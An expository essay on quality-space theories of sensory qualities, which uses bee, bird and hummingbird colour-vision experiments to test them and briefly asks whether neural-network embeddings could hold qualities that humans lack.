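# Animal quality spaces and the possibility of machine qualities that humans lack

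## What a quality space is and why other species test the idea

Quality-space theory is a family of views in philosophy of mind and perception science about what makes a sensory quality the quality it is. On these views, a shade of yellow is the shade it is because of its place among all the colors the same perceiver can tell apart. It is a little greener than one, paler than another, and far from any blue. Philosophers developed the theory mostly using human color, which every author and nearly every reader has experienced. Many animals can tell apart things that people cannot, so their senses provide cases where nobody can rely on memories of their own experience.

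*Bees, flowers and UV* (Lunau, Camargo and Ren, 2025) describes how yellow flowers pollinated by bees in the American tropics differ from those pollinated by hummingbirds. Some parts of the bee-pollinated flowers reflect ultraviolet light, whose wavelengths are too short for the human eye, and other parts absorb it. The hummingbird-pollinated flowers absorb ultraviolet all over. A person can see two plain yellow flowers while a bee sees a patterned flower and a uniform one.

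A bee's eye has receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green, and its color vision combines the signals of all three. A patch of petal that reflects ultraviolet therefore differs in color from the patch beside it, much as orange differs from yellow for a person. Lunau and colleagues, and Kevan, Chittka and Dyer (2001) in *Limits to the salience of ultraviolet*, object to the idea that the bee sees yellow as people do, with an extra marking on top. No human has seen either of the bee's two colors as the bee sees them, but quality-space theory offers a way to say which colors they are.

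### Fixing a quality by its place

The word "quality" can mean either a property that an object appears to have, such as an apple's redness, or the property of the perceiver's sensory state that makes the apple look red. Austen Clark draws this distinction in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000). The state itself is not red. A *mental quality* is the property of the state by which one perceived thing differs from another for the perceiver. A *quality space* is an ordering of mental qualities in which the more alike two qualities are, the closer together they lie.

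Human color is the standard example. Colors differ in hue (red, yellow, green and so on), in saturation (how far the color is from grey) and in brightness. Each of these is a *dimension*, an independent way in which qualities in one space can vary. If hue is an angle around a circle, saturation the distance from the center, and brightness the height, the space is a solid with a column of greys up the middle. Clark points out that three dimensions suffice only for lights and small patches shown under fixed conditions. An isolated light never looks brown, because a thing looks brown only beside something brighter, and gloss, mist and translucency add still more ways for things to look different. The number of dimensions thus depends partly on which stimuli the experimenter chose. Someone who studies a bird doesn't experience the bird's colors, and so lacks the experience that might reveal that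 some stimuli were left out.

To fix a quality by its place is to identify it only by its relations to other qualities. Orange, on Clark's account, is the color midway between red and yellow, more like either of them than like turquoise, and the complement of turquoise (lights of the two colors can mix to white). This definition doesn't mention oranges, since the fruit might have evolved to have some other color, and the same light does not look the same to everyone anyway. If an experimenter asks people with normal color vision to find the chip that is neither bluish nor yellowish in a set of greenish chips, each person consistently picks the same chip, but different people pick different chips. They share the pattern, in that everyone has some chip that occupies that place. Clark compares this to anatomy, where no two people have noses of exactly the same shape, and we recognize a nose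 by its relations to the rest of the body.

Red, yellow and turquoise need the same treatment as orange. The finished theory replaces every color name with a variable and describes the colors only by their similarities to one another.

The philosophers Boghossian and Velleman objected to this in 1991. They argued that people either see a color as having a place among the others or they do not. It seems false that they do, since seeing a patch of red gives no hint that yellower reds exist. But if they do not, nothing in what they see could be a ground for assigning the color its place. Clark accepts that people do not see the place, but replies that a patch can have one without appearing to. In the same way, the weight of a bag of groceries seems to belong to the bag alone, although it depends on the mass of the earth.

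Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, distinguish two claims. The weaker is that experiences form quality spaces, for which they find good evidence, at least within single senses. The stronger, *structuralism*, is that an experience belongs to its type because of its relations to other experiences. A researcher can use a quality space to search the brain for activity with the same layout without being a structuralist. Clark holds the stronger view about sensory qualities, which is the one that other species challenge.

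### Two ways to build the space

Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine used the idea of an ordering of qualities in the 1950s and 1960s, and Clark and David Rosenthal have since developed it in different directions.

Clark builds the space from similarity. If a person cannot tell patch x from patch y, or y from z, but can tell x from z, then the quality of y must lie between those of x and z. Judgments of the form "x is more like y than like z" add constraints, and with enough of them a researcher can compute a layout. The usual technique is *multidimensional scaling*, which turns judgments or choices about similarity into a map with the fewest dimensions that fit the data. Clark uses stimuli to find the order of the qualities, then defines each quality by its similarity to the others, without mentioning stimuli.

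Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, starts with the *just-noticeable difference*, or JND, which is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can reliably detect. Experimenters count a difference as noticed if the perceiver responds to it on some fixed share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more. To build the space, one starts with any stimulus, changes it physically until the perceiver can just tell the difference, and continues one JND at a time in every direction that physical change allows. The space ends where a further change would produce something the perceiver cannot perceive at all. Rosenthal argues that this map of discriminable stimuli is also a map of the perceiver's mental qualities, because nobody could discriminate two stimuli that produced the same quality. The distance between two qualities is the number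 of JNDs between their stimuli. On this account, a quality's immediate neighbors are enough to determine which quality it is, whereas on Clark's approach its relations to the whole space determine this.

Rosenthal takes this approach because an experimenter controls the stimulus but has almost no independent check on what people say about their own experiences. He also cites work by Diana Raffman in which people consciously judged two very slightly different color samples to be identical, yet registered the difference when matching samples. He counts Clark among those who rely on introspection. That description fits Clark's definitions better than his data, because Clark also gets his order from how people match and discriminate stimuli in front of them.

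Discrimination can happen without consciousness, and Rosenthal holds that mental qualities can too. He defines them by their *perceptual role*, the part they play in detecting and discriminating things in the environment. He thinks an account of conscious appearance can be built on perceptual role, but that is a further step. A complete JND map of a bee's colors would not by itself establish that the bee has conscious experiences. There is disagreement about which of the two constructions suits an animal that cannot report anything.

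### Why color has as many dimensions as it does

A receptor cell in the eye absorbs some wavelengths of light more readily than others, but once it has absorbed a photon, its response is the same whatever the photon's wavelength. *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals*, a paper on how to make test colors for any species, starts from this principle, called univariance. Because of it, a single type of receptor cannot distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in intensity. A weak light at a wavelength the receptor absorbs well can have the same effect as a strong light at a wavelength it absorbs badly.

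For example, suppose receptor A absorbs 80% of the photons that reach it at a wavelength of 450 nanometers (billionths of a meter), 50% at 500 and 20% at 550. Receptor B absorbs 20%, 50% and 80% at the same wavelengths.

| Light | Photons A absorbs | Photons B absorbs | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photons at 450 nm | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 200 photons at 450 nm | 160 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 400 photons at 550 nm | 80 | 320 | 0.2 |
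| 200 photons at 500 nm | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 photons at 450 nm plus 100 at 550 nm | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

An animal with only receptor A gets a value of 80 from both the dim light at 450 nm and the bright light at 550 nm, so it can never tell them apart. An animal with both receptors can, because it gets the pairs (80, 20) and (80, 320). Doubling the light at 450 nm doubles both values but leaves A's share of the total at 0.8, so the share depends on the makeup of the light and the total depends on its strength. Two receptor types therefore allow two dimensions, brightness and a *chromatic* dimension, which covers hue and saturation apart from brightness.

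The last two rows are a pair of *metamers*, physically different stimuli that a given perceiver cannot tell apart. One is a single wavelength and the other a mixture of two, but both produce (100, 100). Because the eye's signal is the same for both, no later processing in the brain can recover the difference. A receptor C that absorbs 90% at 500 nanometers and 30% at each of the other two wavelengths would absorb 180 photons from the single light and 60 from the mixture, so the two lights would not be metamers for a perceiver that also had C. Whether two lights are metamers therefore depends on the perceiver as well as the lights.

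More generally, an eye with n types of receptor reduces any spectrum of light to n numbers, so it allows at most n dimensions of color. Intensity scales all n numbers together and accounts for one dimension, leaving n minus 1 chromatic ones. People have three types of cone, so they have two chromatic dimensions (hue and saturation) plus brightness.

By 1801 it was well known that three suitable lights, mixed in the right intensities, could match the appearance of any colored light. Thomas Young inferred from this that the retina had at least three kinds of receptor and probably no more. Clark extends the inference from the eye to the mind. A perceiver's internal states must be able to vary in at least as many independent ways as are needed to explain its discriminations, for the same reason that a switch with four wires cannot connect six people. The quality space therefore has at least as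 many dimensions as the discriminations require, and it can have no more dimensions than there are kinds of receptor.

An animal can have more types of light receptor than its color space has dimensions, but in the honeybee the two numbers match. Karl Daumer showed in 1956 that bees, like people, confuse certain mixtures of two lights with an intermediate light, and that three primaries account for their color matches. Recordings from single cells later found three receptor types with peaks in the ranges he had identified, as Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014) recount in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*. They add that the numbers do not match in every animal, because some receptors play no part in color vision. Kevan and colleagues mention butterflies that may have five color receptors and mantis shrimps with ten or more, but in 2001 it was unknown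 whether these animals' nervous systems compare all those signals. An animal with ten receptor types can have a ten-dimensional color space only if its nervous system compares the signals from all ten.

### How an animal's space can differ

*Color vision in insects*, a review centered on the fruit fly, holds that no one can know how insects perceive color, though researchers can measure their ability to discriminate spectra. A quality-space theorist has to resist that division. If a quality is its place in an order, and discrimination reveals the order, then measuring discrimination is a way of finding out which qualities there are. This idea is hard to test with human color, because anyone who reads that orange lies between red and yellow already remembers all three colors, and cannot easily tell whether they know what orange is like from the description or from memory.

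The color spaces of birds and many other animals may have more dimensions than the human one. According to *Color vision models*, most vertebrates other than mammals are tetrachromats, with color vision based on four receptor types. If an animal uses all four signals to distinguish colors, its space has a third chromatic dimension, and most locations in that space have no counterpart in the human one. A person can write down the coordinates of such a location, but it is unclear whether they specify a color or only how many colors there are and how they are arranged.

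The honeybee's color space has as many dimensions as the human one but covers a shifted range of wavelengths. Its receptors peak at about 344, 436 and 544 nanometers, against roughly 430, 530 and 565 for human cones. Even if the two spaces had exactly the same shape, it is unclear whether the same position in each would mean the same quality. Clark's definitions leave stimuli out, which seems to imply that the bee's quality in the position of orange would be orange, whatever light caused it. Rosenthal identifies a quality by the stimulus it lets a perceiver distinguish from neighboring stimuli, so a quality that picks out ultraviolet should differ from the human quality in the same position.

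Some animals have a sense with no human counterpart. Bats find their way by echoes and certain fish sense electric fields, and we have no human quality space for these senses that we could extend or shift along the spectrum. The theory then needs a principled way to distinguish one sense from another, and Rosenthal proposes one that again uses JNDs. It also needs to establish whether someone who lacks a sense can learn anything about its qualities from a list of the relations among them, the question Thomas Nagel raised about the bat in 1974.

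The same question arises for machines because a trained network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the distances between embeddings order the inputs by similarity. Fleming and Shea note that researchers make the same kind of similarity table from network outputs as from human judgments. If a mental quality were nothing more than a place in such an order, some places in a network's order might be qualities that no human has. Anyone who denies this would need to explain what the bird's order has that the network's lacks.

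## Measuring sensory qualities in animals that cannot report them

Researchers can ask a person whether two colors look alike, but with a bee they have to put sugar on one color and see where the bee lands. To place a quality in a quality space, they need more than a yes or no, because its position depends on which other qualities are near it and how near they are. Behavioral methods differ in how much of this structure they recover, and Clark and Rosenthal disagree about how much any method could recover from an animal.

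### Reward training and color matching

In a classic 1914 experiment, Karl von Frisch trained bees to drink sugar solution from a blue card, then made them choose between that blue and 30 shades of grey. An animal that sees only light and dark should confuse the blue with at least one of the greys. The bees could tell the blue from all of them, so they must have used a chromatic signal. *Animal colour vision* (Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio, 2003) gives the general rule that an animal has color vision if it can tell apart two lights with different spectra, whatever their relative intensity.

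Researchers have found ways to test animals that are hard to train. Toads jump at colored cards that resemble prey, but they lose interest after a while. In 1958 Meng found that they jumped again when he showed them a new color, but not a different grey. One butterfly, *Heliconius charitonius*, cannot learn to look for food on a medium grey because it always goes to the brightest grey. Swihart nevertheless taught these butterflies to visit two different yellows, one after the other, which could not both have been the brightest option.

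Such experiments show that the animal has some chromatic signal, but not how many chromatic dimensions it has or how far apart any two colors lie. A failure to discriminate is also weaker evidence than a success. Von Frisch's bees could not learn to pick one grey over another, yet bees respond to brightness in other situations, and they detect motion without using color. Each result therefore holds only for the kind of behavior tested.

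Color matching, the method Daumer used on bees, reveals how many dimensions an animal's color vision has. An animal with two receptor types, for example, will confuse white with some single wavelength. The work grows quickly with the number of receptor types. For the goldfish, which has four cone types, Christa Neumeyer split the task in two. She first matched three lights to a white without ultraviolet, then showed that the fish could tell this white from one with ultraviolet. Kelber and colleagues think it unrealistic to test butterflies for five dimensions and impossible to test a mantis shrimp with twelve receptor types. Color matching can also underestimate the number of dimensions, because a match is a failure to discriminate, and a badly trained or inattentive animal produces matches too.

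### Thresholds and receptor noise

To measure an animal's just noticeable difference (JND), the experimenter rewards the animal for choosing one of two stimuli and gradually makes the other more similar to the first. Guessing gives 50% correct, and researchers usually define the JND as the difference at which the animal chooses correctly 75% of the time. Rosenthal relies on this procedure for animals because it requires only that they learn to respond differently to different stimuli.

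Measuring discrimination thresholds across the spectrum can also reveal receptors that nobody has recorded. An eye usually discriminates wavelengths best about midway between the peaks of two receptor types, where their sensitivities overlap. Bees have two such regions, as expected with three receptor types. Goldfish and turtles have three such regions, which suggested a fourth receptor type, sensitive to ultraviolet, that was then unknown.

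Nobody could measure a threshold for every color in every species. Vorobyev and Osorio (1998), in *Receptor noise as a determinant of colour thresholds*, therefore proposed to calculate thresholds from the properties of the eye. A receptor's signal fluctuates even when the light stays the same, and an animal will not reliably notice a change in color that is small compared with those fluctuations. The model assumes that the animal compares the signals of its receptor types and ignores overall intensity, and that the receptors are the only important source of noise. For an eye with two receptor types, A and B, the distance between two stimuli is

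ΔS = |Δf_A − Δf_B| / √(e_A² + e_B²)

Here Δf is the change in a receptor type's signal from one stimulus to the other, and e is the standard deviation of the noise in that signal. The noise terms are squared because the variances of independent fluctuations add. A distance of 1 means the difference between the two signal changes is as large as the noise in that difference.

In one common version of the model, the signal is the logarithm of the number of photons absorbed. Suppose the second stimulus gives receptor A about 22% more photons than the first, raising its signal by 0.20, and gives receptor B about 5% more, raising its signal by 0.05. The first row of the table shows the result for plausible amounts of noise, and the other rows vary the numbers.

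| Case | Δf_A | Δf_B | e_A | e_B | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| Both signals rise equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B's signal falls | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.24 |
| Noise in A halved | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.12 |
| Noise in B halved | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.46 |

In the second row, the light is only brighter, and the model treats the two stimuli as the same color. The last two rows show that the noisier receptor limits the animal's color discrimination most. Halving its noise raises the distance by more than half, while halving the noise in B makes little difference.

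Researchers can record receptor noise directly or estimate it from the number of receptor cells. Gawryszewski (2017), in *Colour vision models*, simulates a bird's eye whose four cone types occur in the ratio 1:2:2:4, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1. If noise is independent between cells, pooling four times as many cells halves it, so if the rarest cone type has a noise of 0.10, the most common has 0.05. The formula for four receptor types follows the same pattern as the one for two, but compares every pair of types.

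The model has no adjustable parameters, yet it reproduces the spectral sensitivities of a tree shrew, humans and a songbird, which have two, three and four cone types respectively. It fails for many vertebrates in dim light, probably because they then switch to the achromatic signal. Olsson, Lind and Kelber (2018) add in *Chromatic and achromatic vision* that its predictions depend on assumptions about light level, background, object size and what the animal is doing.

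The main limitation for a theory of qualities, which Kelber and colleagues state, is that the distances measure how easily an animal can tell two stimuli apart. Once it can do so every time, a larger distance is no evidence that the stimuli look less alike. The model also leaves open how the brain combines the signals, because the calculated distance is the same whichever way it combines them.

### One bee with two thresholds

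Dyer and Neumeyer (2005), in *Simultaneous and successive colour discrimination in the honeybee (Apis mellifera)*, showed how much a threshold depends on the test. They trained five honeybees to detect smaller and smaller steps from grey toward blue, and then toward yellow. In one test, the bee had to find a colored star printed on a grey card among plain grey cards, and could see the star only by comparing the color and the grey side by side. In the other, it had to find plain colored squares among plain grey ones. Because it flew from one square to the next, it had to compare what it saw with what it remembered. The bees got sugar water for correct choices and bitter quinine for wrong ones.

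In final tests without rewards, the bees correctly picked the smallest blue step 76.6% of the time when it was a star and 61.8% when it was a square. For yellow, the figures were 73.1% and 62.8%. To reach 75% on blue, a square had to differ from grey almost three times as much as a star did on the color hexagon, a widely used map of bee color. In two dimensions, the area of colors that a bee confuses with grey was therefore about eight times larger for squares. The sample was small, and one bee disappeared before the yellow tests. But each bee did the star task first for each color, so practice should have helped it with the squares.

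The bees also did better than receptor noise seemed to allow. Earlier work had put the smallest color difference they could detect at about 2.3 units of the receptor-noise model, but with the stars they detected a difference of about 0.3. Dyer and Neumeyer suggest that the bee's brain pools signals over space or time, which would average out some of the noise. They also credit the long training. Earlier studies had found that bees make fine distinctions only after *differential conditioning*, in which they meet both the rewarded and the unrewarded color, and not after *absolute conditioning*, in which they meet only the rewarded one.

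These results complicate the idea of a JND map. Rosenthal wants the finest discriminations an individual can make, so he should prefer the stars. For him, success in any test is enough to separate two qualities, while failure may only show that the test was too hard. A JND map of an animal therefore gives the minimum number of qualities it has. Rosenthal also accepts that an individual's repertoire of qualities changes over time, so training might add new ones. It is hard to see what behavior could distinguish a bee that has gained a quality from one that has learned to use a quality it already had.

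Differences in method also complicate comparisons between species. People can distinguish wavelengths one nanometer apart, while the best published figures are four nanometers for honeybees and pigeons and five for goldfish. The human figure comes from two patches seen side by side, and the animal figures come from separate targets. Dyer and Neumeyer think this may explain part of the gap. Their bees, tested with star patterns, detected color differences of about one human just-noticeable difference.

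### Whether an animal's choices show similarity

Clark's construction starts from relative similarity, and Quine had proposed a way to measure it without language. Suppose an animal learns to expect food at one shade of blue, and then also tries a violet but ignores a green. On Quine's test, the violet is more similar to the blue than the green is. Clark pointed out that this test would work for animals, and suggested that the rate at which an animal confuses stimuli might also measure similarity.

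Rosenthal rejects both proposals. Quine admitted that his test leaves many stimuli unrelated to each other, and Rosenthal adds that the results would almost certainly change with the response that the experimenter conditions. He doubts that confusion rates would be robust enough for multidimensional scaling. His deeper objection is that some similarity comparisons have no clear meaning. Orange is more like red than like green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or more like forest green. He sees no hope of applying such a question to animals if we do not know what it means even for people. He would keep to counting JNDs, but he concedes that nobody would build a whole space this way because it would take too long. In Dyer and Neumeyer's experiment, testing each bee in two directions from a single grey took two days.

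*Multidimensional Scaling of Color Similarity in Bees* (Backhaus, Menzel and Kreißl, 1987) reports an attempt to do for bees what Rosenthal thinks confusion data cannot do. The experimenters used twelve colored discs on an upright grey plate more than a meter across. They trained six or seven bees on each color, one bee at a time, giving so little sugar at each landing that the bee had to visit the color several times to fill up. The bee then had three minutes to choose among all twelve discs, none of which had sugar. The experimenters rotated the plate between tests so that the bees could not rely on position, and they counted every approach, touch and landing as a choice.

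Backhaus and colleagues then turned the choices into distances. If bees trained on color k choose color i 30 times and color j 10 times, i gets 75% of the choices between the two. The method assumes that perceived distances vary along a bell curve, so 75% corresponds to 0.67 standard deviations, and j lies 0.67 units farther from k than i does. Twelve colors give 660 such comparisons, from which they estimated the 66 distances between pairs. They then used multidimensional scaling to look for a map that reproduced these distances.

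Two dimensions were enough, one tracking hue and the other saturation. Neither was strongly related to brightness, although the discs differed in brightness more than tenfold. The best fit came from a *city-block metric*, in which the distance between two points is the sum of their differences on each dimension. If two colors differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other, their city-block distance is 7, while their straight-line distance is 5. Straight-line distance, which according to Backhaus and colleagues describes human color space, gave the worst fit of the metrics they tried.

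The number of dimensions is better established than the distance metric or what the axes represent. A *dominance metric*, which counts only the larger of the two differences, fitted about as well as the city-block metric once the researchers rotated the map by about 45 degrees. Rotating the map changes what the axes represent, and Backhaus and colleagues accept that they could be blue against green and ultraviolet against blue-green instead of hue and saturation. The bee's thresholds do not settle which metric is right either. Kelber and colleagues report that a model with elliptical contours fits them almost as well as models with straight-sided contours, which correspond to the city-block and dominance metrics.

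Rosenthal's doubt about robustness seems mistaken for this set of colors. If bees wandered to the wrong discs at random, hundreds of comparisons would not fit a flat map of twelve points. Bees trained on one color also chose a second about as often as bees trained on the second chose the first. The experimenters had kept to the blue-green region partly because choices are less symmetrical in the violet and blue.

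It is less clear that the map represents similarity. A bee may land on the wrong disc because it mistakes the disc's color for the one it learned, or because it notices the difference and tries the disc anyway. Only the second would resemble a judgment that two distinguishable things are alike. A hue difference of 5 nanometers on the map corresponded to 70% correct choices, and von Helversen's threshold experiment of 1972 had found 70% correct at 4.5 nanometers for lights near 490 nanometers. This agreement suggests the choice frequencies measured much the same thing as just-noticeable differences do. The method also fails for colors that bees never confuse, because a proportion of 0% or 100% gives an infinite distance, and Backhaus and colleagues chose colors that were not too different for the bees. The experiment therefore cannot settle a question like Rosenthal's about red, turquoise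 and forest green.

Bees' responses to brightness support Rosenthal's point that the result depends on which response is measured. Bees at a feeding place ignored large differences in brightness, but bees flying spontaneously toward a light can detect an intensity difference of 13.5%. Scaling those spontaneous choices would presumably have produced a map with a brightness dimension. JNDs also vary with the task, but Rosenthal can combine tasks by counting a difference as real if the animal detects it in any of them. Clark would need a rule for combining similarity orders that disagree, and confusion rates do not provide one. For animals, Clark's method is best defended as a practical shortcut to a space that JNDs would define, which is how Rosenthal already regards multidimensional scaling.

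### Whether the qualities are conscious

In 1889, a critic of an early book on animal senses doubted that we can conclude animals see or hear just because organs like ours guide their movements. Some researchers still call what bees do "wavelength information processing" and reserve the term "color vision" for conscious perception. Kelber and colleagues use a behavioral definition of color vision that leaves open whether the perception is conscious, and Rosenthal's just-noticeable-difference (JND) maps leave this open too.

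Many researchers look for markers of consciousness, meaning similarities to humans in behavior or other observable respects. Rosenthal objects that markers are not evidence of consciousness until one has ruled out unconscious perception. His example is a rhesus monkey that Humphrey described in 1974, which lacked the striate cortex, the main cortical area that receives signals from the eyes. People with damage there can have *blindsight*, in which they deny seeing an object but guess its position or shape far better than chance. Rosenthal describes the monkey's behavior as extraordinarily detailed and natural. The monkey could not deny seeing anything, so the claim that its vision was unconscious rests on the comparison with human patients. Even so, the case shows how much apparently normal visual behavior might occur without conscious sight.

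Rosenthal proposes a test based on *change blindness*, in which people fail to notice a change in a scene, sometimes a large one. Other measures can show that they registered the change anyway, and in one experiment some people reported still seeing the old item after it had gone. Chimpanzees and pigeons also miss changes. An experimenter could train a pigeon to peck when something in a display changes. On trials where it failed to peck, a separate measure, such as the speed of its next choice, might show that its visual system had registered the change. If so, and if the pigeon was not merely confused, Rosenthal thinks the best explanation is that it perceived the change unconsciously but not consciously. That would mean that pigeons perceive some things consciously.

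As far as Rosenthal reports, nobody has run the full test. A positive result would show that two of the pigeon's responses draw on different information, which could happen even if neither involved consciousness. The pigeon might also detect the change weakly and need stronger evidence before it pecks. Rosenthal treats people's sincere verbal reports as the best evidence of what they consciously see. The test has to use the pigeon's peck in place of a report, which works only if pigeons peck at what they consciously see.

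## Birds, a fourth cone type and colors outside the rainbow

A fourth type of color receptor allows a third chromatic dimension, which the pigeon in Rosenthal's test may have whether or not it sees anything consciously. Experiments on hummingbirds and budgerigars have tested whether birds use the extra signal.

### Four cone types and their oil droplets

Most birds active by day have four types of *single cone*, the receptor cells that their color vision appears to depend on. *Color vision of the budgerigar (Melopsittacus undulatus)* (Goldsmith and Butler, 2005) gives the wavelengths that each type absorbs best, both across bird species and in the budgerigar, a small Australian parrot. The types are named for parts of the spectrum, not for how the light looks to a bird.

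| Cone type | Peak across bird species | Peak in the budgerigar | Oil droplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet | 363–373 nm or 402–426 nm | 370 nm | Transparent |
| Blue | 430–463 nm | 445 nm | Looks colorless but absorbs some violet and ultraviolet |
| Green | 497–509 nm | 508 nm | Yellow, blocks most light below about 480 nm |
| Red | 543–571 nm | 565 nm | Red, blocks most light below about 540 nm |

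The ultraviolet cone type varies most between species. Its peak sensitivity is in the violet in pigeons and in the ultraviolet in budgerigars and many songbirds, though the violet version still absorbs a good deal of ultraviolet. A change of one or a few amino acids in the pigment accounts for the difference.

In a bird's cone, light passes through a tiny drop of oil before it reaches the pigment. In most cones the oil contains carotenoids, which absorb the shorter wavelengths. All the visual pigments absorb some ultraviolet, but because of the droplets, ultraviolet light stimulates the ultraviolet and blue cones and hardly affects the others. The cone types therefore overlap less in the wavelengths they respond to, and a change in wavelength alters the balance between their responses more clearly.

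Somewhat more than half of a bird's cones are *double cones*, pairs of cells that both contain the same pigment as red cones. Experiments link them to the perception of brightness, movement and pattern, and suggest that they have little or no role in color vision. Birds therefore seem to have more kinds of cone than they use to see color.

People have fewer cone types than birds because mammals lost two of the four cone pigments that early vertebrates had, along with the oil droplets, during a long period of nocturnal life. The ancestors of Old World monkeys and apes later gained a third type when a pigment gene duplicated.

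### A color space with four corners

Suppose a light makes the ultraviolet, blue, green and red cones absorb U, S, M and L photons (the last three letters stand for short, medium and long wavelengths). Dividing each number by the total gives four relative signals:

u = U/T, s = S/T, m = M/T, l = L/T, where T = U + S + M + L

Like receptor A's share in the earlier two-receptor example, the four relative signals do not depend on the strength of the light. They always sum to one, so only three can vary freely. Their possible values fill a *tetrahedron*, a solid with four corners and six edges, just as the relative signals of three cone types would fill a triangle.

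Bird colors can be plotted in a tetrahedron, where each corner represents a light that stimulates only one of the four cone types. Every other color lies at the average of the corners, weighted by how strongly the light stimulates each cone type relative to the others. For example, one light used to test hummingbirds was designed so that ultraviolet cones would account for 15% of the photons absorbed and red cones for 85%. Its color lies on the edge between those two corners, 85% of the way to red. A person has no ultraviolet cones and would see plain red with or without the ultraviolet.

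Grey has four equal signals of 0.25 and lies at the center. If each edge has length 1, the distance between two colors is the square root of half the sum of the squared differences between their signals. The example color lies 0.15 from the red corner and about 0.50 from grey.

These distances are not just-noticeable differences. According to *Hyperspectral imaging in animal coloration research*, the same distance in two parts of the tetrahedron does not mean that birds find the colors equally easy to tell apart. Black and white share the central point because the space leaves out brightness. The receptor-noise model can convert the distances into estimated thresholds, but the estimates depend on its assumptions about the eye. The tetrahedron therefore shows which combinations of signals a bird's eye can send, but only behavioral experiments can establish whether the bird has a different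 quality for each combination.

### Mixtures with a gap

No single wavelength produces purple. A light looks purple to people when it strongly stimulates their blue and red cones but not the green cones, whose sensitivity lies between the two. A single wavelength that reached both the blue and the red cones would stimulate the green cones as well. Purple is therefore a *nonspectral color*, which many researchers define narrowly as a color that mainly stimulates cone types that are not neighbors in the spectrum.

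It is possible to count the kinds of nonspectral color that an eye allows. Put its n cone types in order of peak wavelength and describe each color by the set of types that it mainly stimulates. Each type is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets, not counting the empty one. Some of these are unbroken runs, such as blue and green. The first and last members determine a run. There are n runs with a single member and n(n − 1)/2 with different ends, or n(n + 1)/2 altogether. The rest have a gap, and their number is

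2ⁿ − 1 − n(n + 1)/2

| Cone types | Possible sets | Unbroken runs | Sets with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 16 |

People have one set with a gap, which is purple. Birds have five. Three of them involve two cone types: ultraviolet+green, ultraviolet+red and purple. The other two involve three types. Ultraviolet+purple combines the ultraviolet, blue and red cones, and ultraviolet+yellow combines the ultraviolet, green and red ones. (Light that stimulates green and red cones together looks yellow to people.)

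The count treats each cone type as either on or off, but real cones respond by degrees and their sensitivities overlap. To classify any real color, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, rank the relative signals of the four cone types and ignore any below 1%. They count a color as nonspectral if its two strongest signals come from cone types that are not neighbors, or if its three strongest skip a cone type. They point out that this rule classifies an almost grey color as ultraviolet+green if its ultraviolet and green signals are 0.26 and the other two are 0.24.

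The narrow sense of "nonspectral" also leaves out colors, such as white, that most people would not expect to find in a rainbow. White stimulates all four cone types, with no gap between them, yet no single wavelength looks white. The count of five therefore includes only the combinations of cone signals that have a gap. Each combination covers a whole region of the tetrahedron, and only discrimination tests can show how many different colors a bird can distinguish there.

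### Wild hummingbirds and colored lights

Stoddard and colleagues tested broad-tailed hummingbirds in a mountain field in Colorado in June of 2016, 2017 and 2018. They set up two feeding stations a meter apart, each with a saucer beside a tube that glowed in one color. One saucer held sugar solution and the other water. Each tube contained four light-emitting diodes (ultraviolet, blue, green and red) behind a diffuser, so the researchers could mix lights that a hummingbird's eye should register at chosen points in the tetrahedron. An observer ten meters away recorded which station each arriving bird visited first. The researchers swapped the stations after each trial, which usually lasted 25 visits, so that birds could not learn where the sugar was.

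They ran 19 experiments with more than 6,000 visits. Six checked the method and 13 involved nonspectral colors. The percentages in the table are the share of the total cone signal that should come from the ultraviolet cones.

| Nonspectral color | Pairs of lights tested |
|---|---|
| Ultraviolet+red | 13% mixture and red; 25% mixture and red; 72% mixture and red; 72% mixture and ultraviolet; 75% mixture and 23% mixture |
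| Ultraviolet+green | 33% mixture and green; 33% mixture and ultraviolet; 59% mixture and green; 59% mixture and ultraviolet; 33% mixture and 59% mixture |
| Purple | Purple and blue; purple and red |
| Ultraviolet+yellow | 22% mixture and yellow |
| Ultraviolet+purple | None |

The researchers could not tell most of the birds apart, and newcomers arrived all day, so they used a statistical model that divided the visits between newcomers, who chose at random, and experienced birds. The model estimated how often the experienced birds went to the rewarded color, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The estimates for the 13 nonspectral experiments averaged 0.83, and all were above 0.71. Two tests of red against green, which the birds should have found easy, averaged 0.79.

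When both tubes showed the same color, the average was 0.58. It probably exceeded 0.5 because the model's estimates for experienced birds could not fall below chance, so random variation could only raise them. These controls make it unlikely that the birds found the sugar by smell or by following one another, since either would have helped them just as much when the colors were identical. To keep the birds from using brightness, the researchers matched most pairs for their effect on the double cones. In three experiments the double cones responded too weakly to ultraviolet for this, so the researchers instead made the two lights about equally strong for the ultraviolet cones.

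The hummingbirds told apart the two ultraviolet+green mixtures, which stimulated the green cones almost equally, so they could not have relied on the green signal alone. The mixtures affected the ultraviolet cones differently, but the researchers doubt that these birds distinguish pure ultraviolet lights by intensity. The best explanation is that the birds compared the ultraviolet and green signals, which come from cone types that are not neighbors in the spectrum.

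Stoddard and colleagues say that their results are consistent with four-signal color vision but do not prove it. An animal with only three suitable color signals could probably pass all of their tests. Most of the 13 pairs of lights compared a mixture with one of its own components, or with the same components in another proportion. A three-signal animal would confuse a mixture with another light if both had the same effect on its cones, as ultraviolet+green and blue might for an animal without blue cones, but none of the pairs was of that kind.

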